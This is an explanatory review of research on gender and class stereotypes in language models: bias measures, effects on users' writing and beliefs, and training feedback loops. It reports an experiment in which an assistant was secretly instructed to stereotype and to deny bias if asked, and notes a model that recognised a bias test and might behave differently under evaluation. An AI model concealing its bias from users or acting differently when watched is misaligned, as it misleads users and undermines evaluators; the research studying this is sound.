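*Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) tested eight recent models with Chilean surnames, some of which are common among wealthy families in Santiago. The models strongly associated surnames with status, but the surnames had almost no effect on their decisions. To measure associations, the study had each model divide 100 points among outcomes of different status, such as the prestige of the university a person with a given surname had attended. To measure decisions, it had the models score invented people for university places, jobs, research fellowships and legal aid, showing each profile once with an elite surname and once with a common one.

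The association column shows how many more points the elite surnames received for high status. The last column shows how many standard deviations higher or lower the same profiles scored with an elite surname.

| Model | Association | Effect on decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | +62.1 | 0.000 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +53.6 | +0.002 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | +41.8 | −0.002 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | +40.8 | −0.049 |
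| Qwen 3.7 Max | +36.9 | +0.031 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | +10.0 | −0.021 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | +7.0 | +0.095 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | +6.0 | −0.034 |

Elite surnames are also rarer than common ones, so the study included a set of rare surnames with no link to wealth. The elite surnames received more high-status points than these other rare surnames in all eight models, so the models were not just reacting to unusual names.

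Abdullah X found a correlation of 0.201 between association and effect using the raw differences in score. The standardised differences in the table give about −0.19. Neither is strong evidence by itself, because each is based on only eight points. The usual formula gives a 95% confidence interval of about −0.59 to 0.79 for the correlation of 0.201. The effects on decisions were also so small that there was hardly any variation for the associations to predict.

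The near-zero effects are much better evidence than the correlation. For five models, including the three with the strongest associations, the study ruled out an effect larger than a tenth of a standard deviation in either direction. Llama 4 Maverick, which had one of the weakest associations, came closest to favouring elite names. The estimates for GPT-5.4 Mini and Nano were too imprecise to rule out a small effect.

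Two features of the study limit what can be concluded from the result. Abdullah X calls the measure a "latent association", but it comes from the models' answers to a forced question, and the study did not examine activations. The main decision task also specified how much weight to give each qualification, which left little room for a surname to affect the decision. A smaller set of profiles without the weights also showed no reliable effect.

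The study is about class, so applying it to gender is an inference. A first name such as Maria is a far clearer sign of gender than a surname is of wealth, so gender could be more likely to affect a decision. But developers have probably worked harder to prevent discrimination against women than discrimination based on Chilean surnames. The study shows that a strong association does not necessarily change a decision, and there is no obvious reason this would be true only of class.

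### Implicit tests

Psychologists faced a similar problem with people who reject stereotypes when asked but may still be influenced by them. In the Implicit Association Test, a person sorts words and names as quickly as possible using two keys, each assigned to two categories. Many people are faster when men share a key with career words and women with family words than when the pairs are swapped. Psychologists treat the difference in speed as a sign of an automatic association.

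*Implicit Bias-Like Patterns in Reasoning Models* (Lee and Lai, 2025) describes two tests of implicit bias adapted for language models. Zhao and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 complete sentences, which it did with stereotypes such as women being nurses and men being surgeons, and it then labelled its own sentences as wrong. Bai and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of words such as "home" and "work" and asked them to put a name such as Julia or Ben next to each. Models trained to avoid expressing bias still tended to pair the names and words stereotypically, and Bai and colleagues found that the models' answers on this test correlated with bias in their decisions.

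That correlation is the main evidence for taking implicit tests seriously, and a newer study supports it. *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models* (Jia, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models and reports that stronger implicit associations predicted discriminatory choices in medical decisions. The strongest associations were about race and social class, so the result is less direct evidence about gender. It still conflicts with the surname study, perhaps because a model relies more on associations when it must choose between people using little information than when it scores a detailed profile.

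Both adaptations measure a model's answers. Lee and Lai wanted a measure closer to the reaction times in the human test, so they counted the tokens that reasoning models generate to reach an answer. They told each model to put men with career and women with family, or the reverse, and then asked it to classify a name such as Steve. If a model generates more tokens under the reversed instruction, that pairing presumably requires more work.

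Four of the five models, including OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, used more tokens when the instruction went against the gender stereotype. This held for career and family, for mathematics and the arts, and for science and the arts. Across all ten tests in the study, which also covered subjects such as race and age, o3-mini used 53% more. On the gender tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet instead used more tokens for the stereotyped pairs. Its reasoning often discussed bias and named the Implicit Association Test about 16% of the time. A model that recognises a test may behave differently than it would elsewhere.

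The extra tokens are hard to interpret. All five models also used more tokens when told to put flowers with unpleasant words and insects with pleasant ones, so the method detects familiar pairings whether or not they are harmful. The experiment also did not include decisions about people, and a model that uses more tokens to put Steve with family may still put him there every time.

A model's written reasoning also doesn't reliably predict how biased its answer will be. *Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?* (Rajwal, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured bias in five models' written reasoning and in their answers to questions about stereotypes. The correlation between the two was below 0.6 in most cases. The reasoning did have some influence, because adding unbiased reasoning to the prompt made all five models' answers less biased.

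Reasoning can also change the result of an implicit test. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that turning reasoning on reduced the measured bias by up to 91% in some settings, though Jia and colleagues found no significant reduction. If a model's score depends on whether reasoning is on, an auditor has to measure the association in the mode that people will use.

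### Why the link is often weak

Some tests don't measure what they are supposed to. In *Understanding and Meeting Practitioner Needs When Measuring Representational Harms*, Harvey, Sheng and colleagues (2025) interviewed 12 people whose job is to evaluate systems built on language models. One had considered a dataset meant to measure gender bias in hate speech detection, but found that many of its examples contained gendered words and had nothing to do with gender bias. Others kept finding mislabelled examples. Half were uncomfortable using public tests, partly because a model may have seen the questions during training. Harvey and colleagues also cite earlier studies, including a 2021 paper by Blodgett and colleagues, that found such tests often rest on unclear concepts or fail to measure them meaningfully.

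Bad test items weaken a correlation even when a real link exists. If the errors in the two measures are random and unrelated, the standard formula is:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

Reliability here means the share of the variation in a measure that isn't random error. If it is 50% for both measures, a true correlation of 0.8 will look like 0.4. A weak correlation can therefore result from poor tests even when the true link is strong. Poor tests can also produce a false correlation, for instance when both contain the same flawed questions.

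The two measures may also concern different things. The model in Havinga's study followed stereotypes when guessing people's roles but slightly favoured women in decisions. In such a case, the internal measure can be accurate and still wrongly predict which gender the model's decisions favour.

A popular explanation is that post-training hides a model's associations without removing them. In the surname study, four models gave elite surnames more status when forced to answer, but gave no surname any status when allowed to say that a surname was not enough information. This fits the explanation, since the models could produce the association but did not always state it. On the pronoun puzzles, though, post-training hid rather little. Sivakumar and colleagues compared two models before and after training to follow instructions, and the average internal bias fell from 41% to 34% in one and from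 31% to 29% in the other. The pattern across jobs hardly changed, with correlations of 0.98 and 0.99. Post-training may suppress a stereotype in the situations it covers and leave it visible elsewhere.

The best-supported explanation is that facts about the case outweigh the association. In the pronoun puzzles, Llama 3 8B's average bias was 49% when grammar allowed either job and 7% when only one answer was right. The model and the jobs stayed the same, and only the amount of evidence in the sentence changed. A detailed résumé or exam results could have the same effect in a decision about a person.

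If that is right, internal associations should matter most where a model has little other information. Researchers could test this by giving the same models the same applicants and removing the qualifications one at a time, to see when the applicant's gender starts to affect the result.

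## How stereotyped output affects readers and writers

Stereotyped output can change what its users write, believe, choose or feel. One effect can occur without the others. A person who accepts a phone's suggestion of "he" for a surgeon has written a stereotype but may not believe it, and a picture can insult a woman without changing her opinion of women. Researchers have tested all four effects, mostly in single sessions with output they controlled. Much of the evidence on beliefs, choices and feelings comes from studies of pictures and may not apply to text.

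### Writing a career plan with a biased assistant

In *Contaminated Collaboration*, Hossain, Rabbi and colleagues (2026) tested whether students would carry a chatbot's stereotypes into their own essays. They asked 123 undergraduates, most of them close to finishing their degrees, to write a career plan for one of four invented recent graduates. Each graduate had a male and a female version that differed only in name and pronouns. Every biography included two agentic and two communal experiences. For example, one graduate had built a circuit prototype and started a photography business (agentic), and had helped flood victims and counselled new students (communal).

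Forty students wrote without AI, 41 used a neutral assistant and 42 used a biased one. Both assistants ran on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, and only their hidden instructions differed. The neutral assistant's instructions were to avoid stereotypical jobs and consider only the person's experiences, skills and interests. The biased assistant's instructions described men as naturally ambitious and suited to leadership, and women as naturally warm and supportive. Its instructions were also to suggest stereotypically male jobs for men and stereotypically female jobs for women, and to deny being biased if asked.

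The students worked in a laboratory where they could not open other AI tools. Those with an assistant had to send it at least three messages, and all of them submitted their own final text. Software then labelled each sentence as agentic or communal. A recommended career counted as matching the stereotype if the graduate's gender made up more than 60% of its American workforce.

| Group | Agentic sentences, essays about men | Agentic sentences, essays about women | Gap in points | Careers matching the stereotype |
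|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 75.0% | 63.2% | 11.7 | 45.0% |
| Neutral assistant | 67.6% | 64.4% | 3.2 | 39.0% |
| Biased assistant | 72.3% | 48.1% | 24.2 | 71.4% |

The biased assistant mainly changed the essays about women. Essays about men had a similar share of agentic sentences in all three groups. Students with the biased assistant recommended a mostly female occupation for 70% of the women, while those with the neutral assistant did so for 15%.

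Hossain and colleagues suggest that a neutral assistant may even weaken the stereotypes students already hold, but the evidence is thin. The difference between 39% and 45% comes from 16 of 41 students versus 18 of 40, and the order reverses if the threshold for a stereotyped occupation is 55% instead of 60%. The match rate can also be low because students recommend the same kinds of occupations to men and women. Students with the neutral assistant recommended male-dominated occupations for 62% of the men and 60% of the women. A group that recommended engineering to everybody would score about 50% and look fairly free of stereotypes.

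The essays also don't show that the biased assistant changed what students thought about women, because students could ask it to write the whole plan and then edit the result. When the biased model wrote plans alone, 74% of the careers in them matched the stereotype, almost the same as in the students' essays. The gap in agentic sentences was 34 points in the model's plans and 24 points in the students' essays. Students seem to have accepted most of the model's career suggestions while rewriting some of the language.

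None of the 83 students with an assistant reported anything unusual about its suggestions, and both groups gave similar ratings of how much it had influenced them. The question about unusual suggestions was optional, so some students may have noticed a pattern and left the answer blank. Only 34 of the 123 participants were women, too few to compare how women and men responded to the assistant.

The biased model was far more stereotyped than an ordinary chatbot is likely to be, because the researchers had told it to stereotype. The difference in agentic language between men and women was 1.9 standard deviations in the plans it wrote alone, compared with about 0.27 in the ChatGPT recommendation letters that Wan and colleagues studied. The experiment is good evidence that people will pass on strong stereotypes from an assistant, and that a company could cause this with a few sentences of hidden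 instructions. It does not measure how much stereotyping a standard chatbot adds to students' writing.

### Suggestions of one word at a time

Phone keyboards offer a weaker kind of help, usually three possible next words. Baumler and Daumé (*When Stereotypes GTG*, 2026) had 414 people write stories on their phones, 340 of them with such suggestions. Each person continued seven openings, such as "I went to the doctor yesterday. The doctor said that". For each story written with suggestions, a model offered words that either fitted or contradicted a gender stereotype. The table shows how many male characters people wrote for every female one.

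| Character | No suggestions | Stereotyped suggestions | Counter-stereotyped suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 6.3 | 7.6 | 1.2 |
| Detective | 6.4 | 10.3 | 1.4 |
| President | 14.7 | 34.3 | 2.4 |

Stereotyped suggestions made no significant difference compared with no suggestions. The apparent exception, the ratio for presidents, could change greatly with a few stories because women presidents were so rare in both groups. The group without suggestions had only 74 people, so the study could have missed a modest effect.

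Counter-stereotyped suggestions reduced the share of male detectives and presidents and increased the share of female detectives and doctors. Men still outnumbered women in all three roles, although the suggestions always favored a female character. People were less willing to accept a word that made a detective or president female than one that made the character male.

Baumler and Daumé estimate that if a keyboard suggested female detectives half the time, about 25.5% of the detectives in the resulting stories would be women. That is close to women's actual share of American detectives, 26.3% in 2023. The keyboard would therefore have to suggest women about twice as often as they appear in the workforce for the stories to match it. The estimate assumes that the share of women in stories changes linearly between the two extremes the researchers tested, so the true figure could differ.

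The writers had strong stereotypes of their own. When they wrote without suggestions, about six out of seven doctors whose gender they specified were men. Many recent chatbots make most doctors women, so someone writing with one might include more women doctors than they would alone. Neither this experiment nor the one with career plans tested this.

Some people may be easier to influence than others. Participants who rated their English as elementary overrode the suggestions less often than any other group. Participants' own gender made no significant difference. Participants were more willing to accept a female detective if they reported that their close friends saw women as more competent than men.

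### A null result without a stereotype to pass on

An earlier experiment found no sign that writing assistants spread gender bias. In *Unraveling Downstream Gender Bias from Large Language Models*, Wambsganss, Su and colleagues (2023) studied 231 people who reviewed business plans in German. Of these, 52 were students in a university class who received general writing advice. The researchers recruited the others online and gave them either no help or suggested sentences from GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5.

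They measured whether each word in a review appeared more often near men's words or women's:

score = log(probability of the word near men's words ÷ probability of the word near women's words)

A score of zero means no lean. The averages for the four online groups ranged from −0.10 to 0.12, with no significant differences between them. Individual scores varied so much that groups of 40 to 50 people could reliably reveal only differences of about 0.3 or more.

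The suggestions contained no measurable gender bias, so the writers had no stereotype to adopt or resist. Inside the GPT-2 model, men's names were much closer than women's to words about careers, but a second test that used whole sentences found no significant bias. The online groups reviewed a business that offered ski instruction, and Wambsganss and colleagues acknowledge that gender stereotypes were unlikely to appear in such reviews. A medical case might have produced a different result, because German has separate words for male and female doctors.

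The null result is therefore compatible with the career-plan experiment, because a writing assistant can have a stereotyped association in its representations without making stereotyped suggestions for writers to pass on.

### Believing a chatbot's stereotype

*Humanlike AI Can Strengthen Women's Belief in Sexist Stereotypes* reports four experiments with 2,774 American adults in which a chatbot stated the stereotype that links mathematics with men. Politically conservative women thought the statement was more accurate when the chatbot had lifelike features. This seemed to be because they trusted the chatbot more and were more inclined to see it as having a mind.

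Liberal women and conservative men showed no such effect. In the last experiment, the chatbot stated a different gender stereotype that liberals are more inclined to believe, and this time it indirectly influenced liberal women. The proposed explanation is that people are most receptive to a stereotype about their own group when it also fits their politics. An average across all users could hide such an effect.

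These experiments compared a lifelike chatbot with a less lifelike one and showed that presentation can affect how believable a stereotype seems, which is useful for anyone designing a chatbot's name, face or manner. They provide less evidence about how much the statement itself changed anyone's beliefs, because measuring that requires a comparison with people who never saw it. A direct claim about mathematics is also easier to notice and dispute than a story in which the mathematician happens to be a man.

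Allan, Azcona and colleagues (2025), in *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction*, tested subtler text by having GPT-3.5 write character descriptions. They controlled which gendered traits the descriptions contained and studied their influence on first impressions. In four experiments with 782 people, recommendations that used stereotypical traits were persuasive even without an explanation. The researchers report that the model's text could reverse people's existing bias as well as amplify it. But a first impression of an invented character may not last, and it differs from a belief about women or men in general.

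### Pictures and automatic associations

Other experiments on belief used pictures instead of text. In *Biased AI Outputs Can Impact Humans’ Implicit Bias*, Sim, Brigham and colleagues (2025) asked 1,881 American adults across three studies to try what appeared to be a new image generator. Participants chose prompts from a list and saw four pictures for each. Twelve of the prompts were occupations, half stereotypically male (such as physicist) and half stereotypically female (such as nurse). Some participants saw only pictures of objects, such as books and phones.

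Afterwards they took an Implicit Association Test on gender and brilliance. The table shows the average scores, where a higher score means a stronger link between men and brilliance.

| What participants saw | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only objects | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| Only the stereotypical gender in each job | 0.18 | not tested | not tested |
| Mostly the stereotypical gender | 0.15 | not tested | not tested |
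| Equal numbers of women and men | 0.22 | not tested | 0.17 |
| Only the other gender | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| No pictures at all | not tested | 0.18 | not tested |

Stereotyped pictures did not strengthen the association. This null result is fairly informative because the pictures closely resembled what the generator, Stable Diffusion XL, produced when the prompt did not mention gender. For the fully stereotyped pictures, the 95% confidence interval excludes an increase of more than about 0.16 standard deviations. A smaller increase is possible and could matter across millions of users.

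In the first study, counter-stereotyped pictures, with women as physicists and men as nurses, weakened the association clearly compared with pictures of objects. In the second, the counter-stereotyped group scored significantly lower only than people who had seen no pictures (p = 0.049). In the third, the effect disappeared. Sim and colleagues suggest that participants in February 2025 may have felt overwhelmed by political news, but they did not test this. Simply pooling the three studies gives averages of 0.16 for the objects group and 0.13 for the counter-stereotyped group, a difference that chance could easily produce.

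None of the pictures in the first study changed participants' stated beliefs about gender and brilliance. More frequent users of image generators did express more sexist views, but this is only a correlation. Their views could have come first, or something else could explain both.

An experiment with ordinary web searches found stronger effects. In *Online images amplify gender bias*, Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues (2024) had 423 Americans look up 22 occupations each. One group found pictures on Google Images and another found descriptions on Google News. A control group searched for unrelated things such as apples and guitars. After each search, participants rated the gender they associated with an occupation, from −1 for female to 1 for male.

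The group that searched for pictures gave more strongly gendered ratings than either of the other groups, by 0.06 on average. The difference was larger for some occupations. The average rating for "model" was −0.32 in the text group and −0.62 in the picture group. The text group's ratings were about as strongly gendered as the control group's.

Part of the reason is that text can leave gender out. A news article can say what a doctor did without using "he" or "she", but a photograph of the doctor usually suggests a gender. Guilbeault told Stanford University in an interview that pictures "force the communicator to convey gender". The null result for news text therefore does not show that gendered text is harmless. Chatbot stories often give each character a name and a pronoun, so they may be closer to pictures than to news articles in this respect.

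Pictures may also have a stronger effect than descriptions even when both make gender obvious. Participants who uploaded a gendered picture gave ratings with an average strength of 0.41, compared with 0.35 for those who uploaded a gendered description. But participants chose what to upload, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the one between randomly assigned groups.

Guilbeault and colleagues also gave participants an Implicit Association Test, which measured how strongly they associated men with science and women with the liberal arts. The picture group scored higher than the control group both immediately afterwards and three days later. The picture and text groups did not differ statistically significantly in the immediate test. The evidence that the effect lasted three days comes from this test, whose results the researchers call suggestive, partly because its scores were less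 stable across their studies than the direct ratings.

The two picture experiments got different results on whether stereotyped images strengthen automatic associations. They used different tests, and Guilbeault's participants looked up more occupations and had to find and upload each picture themselves. Sim and colleagues think their participants may have seen too few pictures to strengthen an association they already had. That is plausible, but confirming it would take an experiment that varied only the number of pictures.

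### Choosing from what the software offers

Software can change people's choices without changing their beliefs. Suppose an image generator offers four pictures of a nurse, three of which show women. A user who picks at random will choose a picture of a woman 75% of the time. If only two of the pictures show women, that drops to 50%, even though the user's opinion of nurses hasn't changed.

Gao, Xia and Zhong (2025) collected 1,110 images from ChatGPT, Midjourney and Canva for *Stereotypes in Artificial Intelligence-Generated Content*, and found that the generators exaggerated stereotypes about sex and race. They also ran five preregistered experiments with 2,994 American adults, who were more likely to select stereotyped content when the software offered more of it. Participants' existing biases also contributed to their choices.

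Telling participants about the problem could lead them to avoid stereotypes they considered harmful, but it did not reduce their use of ones they considered harmless. A teacher who sees nothing wrong with a picture of a smiling woman nurse might still use it after a warning, even if every other nurse in the lesson is also a woman. Gao and colleagues found that offering people content that was less stereotyped could reduce biased choices.

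However, people may not welcome a selection that reverses stereotypes. When Sim and colleagues asked participants in their third study to choose a policy for generated pictures, 44% wanted the pictures to reflect the real shares of women and men in each job, and 32% wanted equal numbers. Only 4% wanted to show more women than men to help reduce inequality. Just 1.3% wanted pictures that exaggerate real differences, as those from image generators often do.

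These preferences depended partly on what participants had just seen. Women who had seen only objects mostly preferred accuracy, while women who had seen equal or counter-stereotyped pictures mostly preferred equal numbers. Men's preferences did not change significantly. A survey taken before people use a balanced system may therefore underestimate how much women would like it.

The choice experiments used pictures, which a user can compare at a glance. A chatbot usually gives one answer, so a user who wants an alternative has to notice the stereotype and ask again. The keyboard experiment is the closest equivalent for text, and it shows that people do not accept every option equally. Choosing a picture or a word is also a much smaller decision than choosing a career, and none of these studies measured whether participants changed their life plans.

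### Harm that people feel

Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Machine Learning Harms from Stereotypes Requires Understanding Who Is Harmed*, distinguished two kinds of harm. "Pragmatic" harm is a change in someone's beliefs, attitudes or behaviour towards a group. "Experiential" harm is a bad feeling, such as shame or distress, that a person reports after encountering a stereotype. They tested for both using mistakes made by software that recognises objects in photographs.

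First they asked 80 people which of 80 objects were stereotypically linked with women or men. More than half of the participants agreed on only 13 objects, such as handbags for women and ties for men. Nobody chose keyboards, although earlier researchers had treated a link between keyboards and men as a stereotype.

In the test for pragmatic harm, 600 people searched a simulated phone album. Some searched for an oven and got pictures of women without ovens, a mistake that reinforces a stereotype. Others searched for an oven and got pictures of men without ovens, or searched for a bowl and got pictures of women. The researchers then asked participants who uses ovens, who tends to be the homemaker and how warm and competent women are. They also measured emotions towards women and benevolent sexism, and had participants label and caption pictures. After correcting for the number of tests, they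 found none of the significant effects they had predicted.

In two other experiments, people directly rated how harmful they found different mistakes, on a scale from 0 to 9. The first had 100 participants, and the second had 300 and used a larger set of objects. The table shows how much more harmful participants found mistakes that reinforce stereotypes.

| Comparison | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
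| With neutral mistakes, first experiment | +1.06 | +0.18 (not significant) |
| With neutral mistakes, second experiment | +0.67 | +0.33 |
| With mistakes that violate stereotypes, first experiment | +0.73 | −0.16 (not significant) |
| With mistakes that violate stereotypes, second experiment | +0.25 | −0.34 |

Women consistently felt worse about mistakes that reinforced stereotypes. In the second experiment, men also felt worse about these mistakes than about neutral ones, but mistakes that violated stereotypes bothered them more, especially when they involved things people wear. For example, men found it more harmful when the software wrongly detected lipstick on a man than on a woman.

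That reaction fits Koenig's finding that people think men should avoid looking feminine. Wang and colleagues suggest that it may come from a perceived threat to masculinity or from hostility towards transgender people, and argue that, if so, developers should give it less weight. A developer who only minimised reported harm could enforce the rule that men should not wear lipstick. But deciding whose distress counts is a moral judgement that developers cannot make from the ratings alone.

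Differences in how the studies were designed make the contrast between felt harm and unchanged beliefs less sharp. In the test of beliefs, each person saw one kind of mistake and then answered questions about women in general, while people in the tests of feeling each rated several kinds, which makes small differences easier to detect. The questions about feelings also mentioned harm or distress directly, so participants may have guessed what the researchers expected. The results still show that someone can find a stereotype upsetting without a measurable change in their beliefs, and studies that record only beliefs would miss this. Under Chien and Danks's definition of representational harm, such feelings matter in themselves.

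These participants were reacting to obvious errors in photo searches. A story about a male surgeon contains no error, so a woman who reads it may feel nothing unless she sees the same pattern repeatedly. A man who receives a harsh answer about a quarrel with his girlfriend may feel worse than anyone looking at a misplaced oven. We can't estimate the size of either reaction from Wang and colleagues' ratings.

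### What one session can show about ordinary use

Random assignment makes the experiments good at showing cause and effect. If students with a biased assistant write differently from students with a neutral one, the assistant is the most likely reason. But because the researchers control the assistant's output, it may not resemble what people usually receive. In the two writing experiments that found clear effects, the researchers had told the models which gender or stereotype to favour.

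The effects were smaller or absent when the output was closer to normal. Sim and colleagues' stereotyped pictures did not strengthen participants' associations, and the ordinary web pictures in Guilbeault and colleagues' experiment changed ratings by an average of 0.06. But neither experiment matches the stories many recent chatbots write, in which engineers and nurses are both women. Sim and colleagues' counter-stereotyped pictures showed women as engineers and men as nurses. The chatbots' stories might weaken the belief that engineering is for men while strengthening the belief that nursing is for women, and an average score could hide both changes.

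The participants also had less at stake than ordinary users. Baumler and Daumé point out that people continuing someone else's story may lack a plan of their own, which could make them rely more on suggestions. Someone describing a real appointment already knows whether the doctor was a woman, so a keyboard's suggestions are unlikely to change that detail. They might still change how the person describes the doctor's manner. A student writing their own career plan would also have more reason to reject an unsuitable job suggestion than one writing a plan for an invented graduate.

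The experiments could also underestimate the effects because participants used a laboratory prototype for only a short session. In daily life, people may use the same assistant every day for months, trust it more than a prototype and ask it about things they do not know.

A more realistic writing experiment would use an unmodified chatbot, and it would have to be much larger. Suppose the chatbot left a gap of 0.2 standard deviations in agentic language between students' essays about men and about women. To have an 80% chance of detecting that gap at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 390 essays on each gender. The biased group in Hossain and colleagues' experiment wrote 19 essays about men and 23 about women.

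## Whether the effects build up over time

Nearly all the experiments on readers and writers lasted only one session, so they can't show whether small changes grow as people keep using language models, or whether later models learn from those changes. Two feedback loops could make the changes grow.

The first loop runs through training data. A chatbot writes stories with few women surgeons, users post them online, and a developer collects the posts with other web text to train the next model. The second loop runs through people. Someone who has read many such stories may come to expect surgeons to be men. They may then write that way, or prefer the story with the male surgeon when a developer asks for feedback, and later models learn from both. Filtering out machine-written text would interrupt the first loop but not the second.

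### A worked example

An invented example shows when the first loop would matter. Let *s* be the share of women among the people who have a certain role in the training text, *h* their share in text by human writers, and *m* the share of the training text that models wrote. After each round of training:

s(next) = (1 − m) × h + m × f(s)

Here f(s) is the share of women in a model's own writing after it has learned from text with the share *s*:

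f(s) = s^1.5 ÷ (s^1.5 + (1 − s)^1.5)

This formula increases the share of whichever gender is in the majority and leaves an even split unchanged. It has the same effect as sampling between two words at a temperature of about 0.67.

Suppose *h* is 0.4, *m* is 0.5 and *s* starts at 0.4. Then 0.4^1.5 is 0.253 and 0.6^1.5 is 0.465, so women make up 0.253 ÷ (0.253 + 0.465), or 35.2%, of the people the model puts in the role. Half of the next training text has 40% women and half has 35.2%, so the overall share is 37.6%. Another round lowers it to 36.0%, and it eventually settles at about 32.6%.

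Women's share of the role in the training text settles at 32.6% because human writers keep supplying text in which the share is 40%. When the training text has 32.6% women, the model writes text with 25.1%, and the average of 25.1% and 40% is 32.6% again. The table shows this share under this assumption and three others.

| Round | Human text stays at 40% | Human text drifts too | No human text | Post-training favours women |
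|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40.0% | 40.0% | 40.0% | 40.0% |
| 1 | 37.6% | 37.6% | 35.2% | 51.0% |
| 2 | 36.0% | 35.8% | 28.7% | 58.1% |
| 5 | 33.5% | 32.1% | 4.4% | 63.4% |
| 10 | 32.7% | 27.4% | 0.0% | 63.7% |
| 20 | 32.6% | 18.9% | 0.0% | 63.7% |

The "drifts too" column adds the second loop to the first by moving human writing a tenth of the way towards the latest training text after every round. The decline slows after the first few rounds but never stops, and by round 20 only 26.1% of the people in the role are women even in human writing.

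In the last column, human text stays at 40% women, but post-training triples the odds of a woman in each model, close to the 3.14-fold rise in the OLMo 3 experiment. The loop then runs in the opposite direction, and women end up as 87% of the people the model puts in the role. The same push toward women would reduce men from 10% of nurses in human writing to about 5% in the training text and 0.4% in the model's stories.

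The share of women depends heavily on how much of the training text models write. With human text fixed at 40% women and no push from post-training, the share settles at 38.7% if models write a fifth of the training text, and at 11.7% if they write four fifths. Once models write more than two thirds, the result can also depend on the starting share. At four fifths, with the same human text, a share that starts at 40% falls to 11.7%, while one that starts at 65% rises to 75.6%. A temporary push from post-training could therefore have a permanent effect.

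Real training is less tidy. Developers filter and select their text, and outsiders don't know what *m* is for any leading model.

### Training models on their own output

Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, proved a general limit on the first loop. In their set-up, a dataset grows each round by a fixed number of human-labelled examples and a fixed number that the latest model has labelled. If no model exaggerates the bias in its training data by more than a certain amount, then:

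largest total drift = one model's exaggeration × (all new examples ÷ new human examples)

The worked example follows this rule. Once the model settles, the share of women in its output is about 7.5 percentage points lower than in its training text. Half of the new text is human-written, so the multiplier is 2, and the share ends up about 15 points lower than in human writing. The proof assumes that human examples never change, so it covers only the first loop.

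The limit is useful only if each model copies its data fairly closely. Taori and Hashimoto tested this with software that labels photographs with an activity, such as cooking, and the gender of the person doing it. In activities where women were a clear majority, they averaged about 70% of the people, but the first model already answered "female" 90% of the time. With a multiplier of 2, that 20-point exaggeration allows a drift of 40 points, which would take the figure past 100%. After 16 rounds, the model answered "female" for 95% of these pictures when it had labelled half of the new data, and 97% when it had labelled four fifths. For activities with mostly men, its answers drifted towards "male".

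Most of that drift happened before the feedback loop began. The first model added 20 points to the human figure, and 16 rounds of feedback added only 5 to 7 more. Fixing the first model's exaggeration would have prevented most of the drift.

The method used to generate text also affects the drift. Taori and Hashimoto retrained GPT-2 on its own sentence completions and counted quotation marks, a sign of repetitive text. With ordinary sampling from the more likely words, the average rose from 0.4 to 0.6 per completion over 13 rounds. With beam search, which looks for the most probable passage, it rose from 2.5 to 5.7. They did not measure gender in this test, but favoring the most probable word could exaggerate a gender majority in the same way.

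*Fairness Feedback Loops* (Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot, 2024) examined the extreme case in which each image generator learns only from the previous one's pictures. With a set of celebrity faces, the smaller of the two gender groups eventually disappeared from the output. With another set of faces, which had roughly equal numbers of women and men at the start, the pictures deteriorated but the gender balance held. The formula in the worked example also changes an unequal split and leaves an equal one alone. In Wyllie and colleagues' other tests, using original data for half of the training set slowed the decline considerably. Choosing more balanced training batches also helped, though it couldn't fully restore groups that the generator rarely produced.

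Medical images show a milder version of the same drift. *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability* (2026) reports that men's share rose from 53% in authentic images to 70% by the fourth generation of models trained on synthetic images.

### Five rounds of biographies

Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, ran a more direct test of gender in text. They trained a small Qwen model with half a billion parameters on 27,752 human-written biographies from 28 professions. They then had the model write new biographies, trained on those, and repeated the process for five rounds.

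They did this in four runs. In two, they kept training the same model, and in the other two they began each round with a fresh copy, so only the text carried over. In one run of each pair, they had the model continue the first 30 tokens of a real biography, and in the other they showed it three real biographies as examples.

After each round, the model read real biographies that it had not trained on and chose between the right profession and a similar one, such as nurse and physician. A higher gap score in the table means a larger difference in how well the model recognised women and men in the same profession.

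| Round | Same model, continuing | Same model, from examples | Fresh copy, continuing | Fresh copy, from examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.18 | 13.18 | 13.18 | 13.18 |
| 1 | 15.84 | 16.36 | 17.51 | 16.39 |
| 2 | 15.37 | 18.82 | 17.40 | 16.44 |
| 3 | 15.90 | 15.64 | 14.15 | 18.15 |
| 4 | 20.37 | 13.93 | 18.34 | 19.66 |
| 5 | 19.38 | 13.45 | 17.92 | 18.90 |

The gap grew in the first round of every run, and in three runs it ended well above where it started. In the first of those three, the model became steadily better at recognising female nurses than male ones, and male professors than female ones. This is fairly good evidence that a model's own text can strengthen gender associations.

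The evidence that the effects keep strengthening is weaker. The scores move up and down from round to round, and one run ended almost where it began. By then, that model scored 24.6% on a four-option general-knowledge test, about what guessing would give, so its small gap may only mean that it had stopped working properly. Training on the human biographies had also raised the gap from 10.32 to 13.18 before the loop began, about as much as the first round of model text added.

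Proskurina and colleagues argue that bias grows before a model visibly deteriorates. The first round supports this, because the gap rose while general knowledge hardly changed. But in the run with the highest gap, the gap grew most in round four, when the general-knowledge score had already fallen from 42% to 34%. They also point out that the models became better at predicting text throughout, but they measured this on each round's own training text, which may itself have become more predictable.

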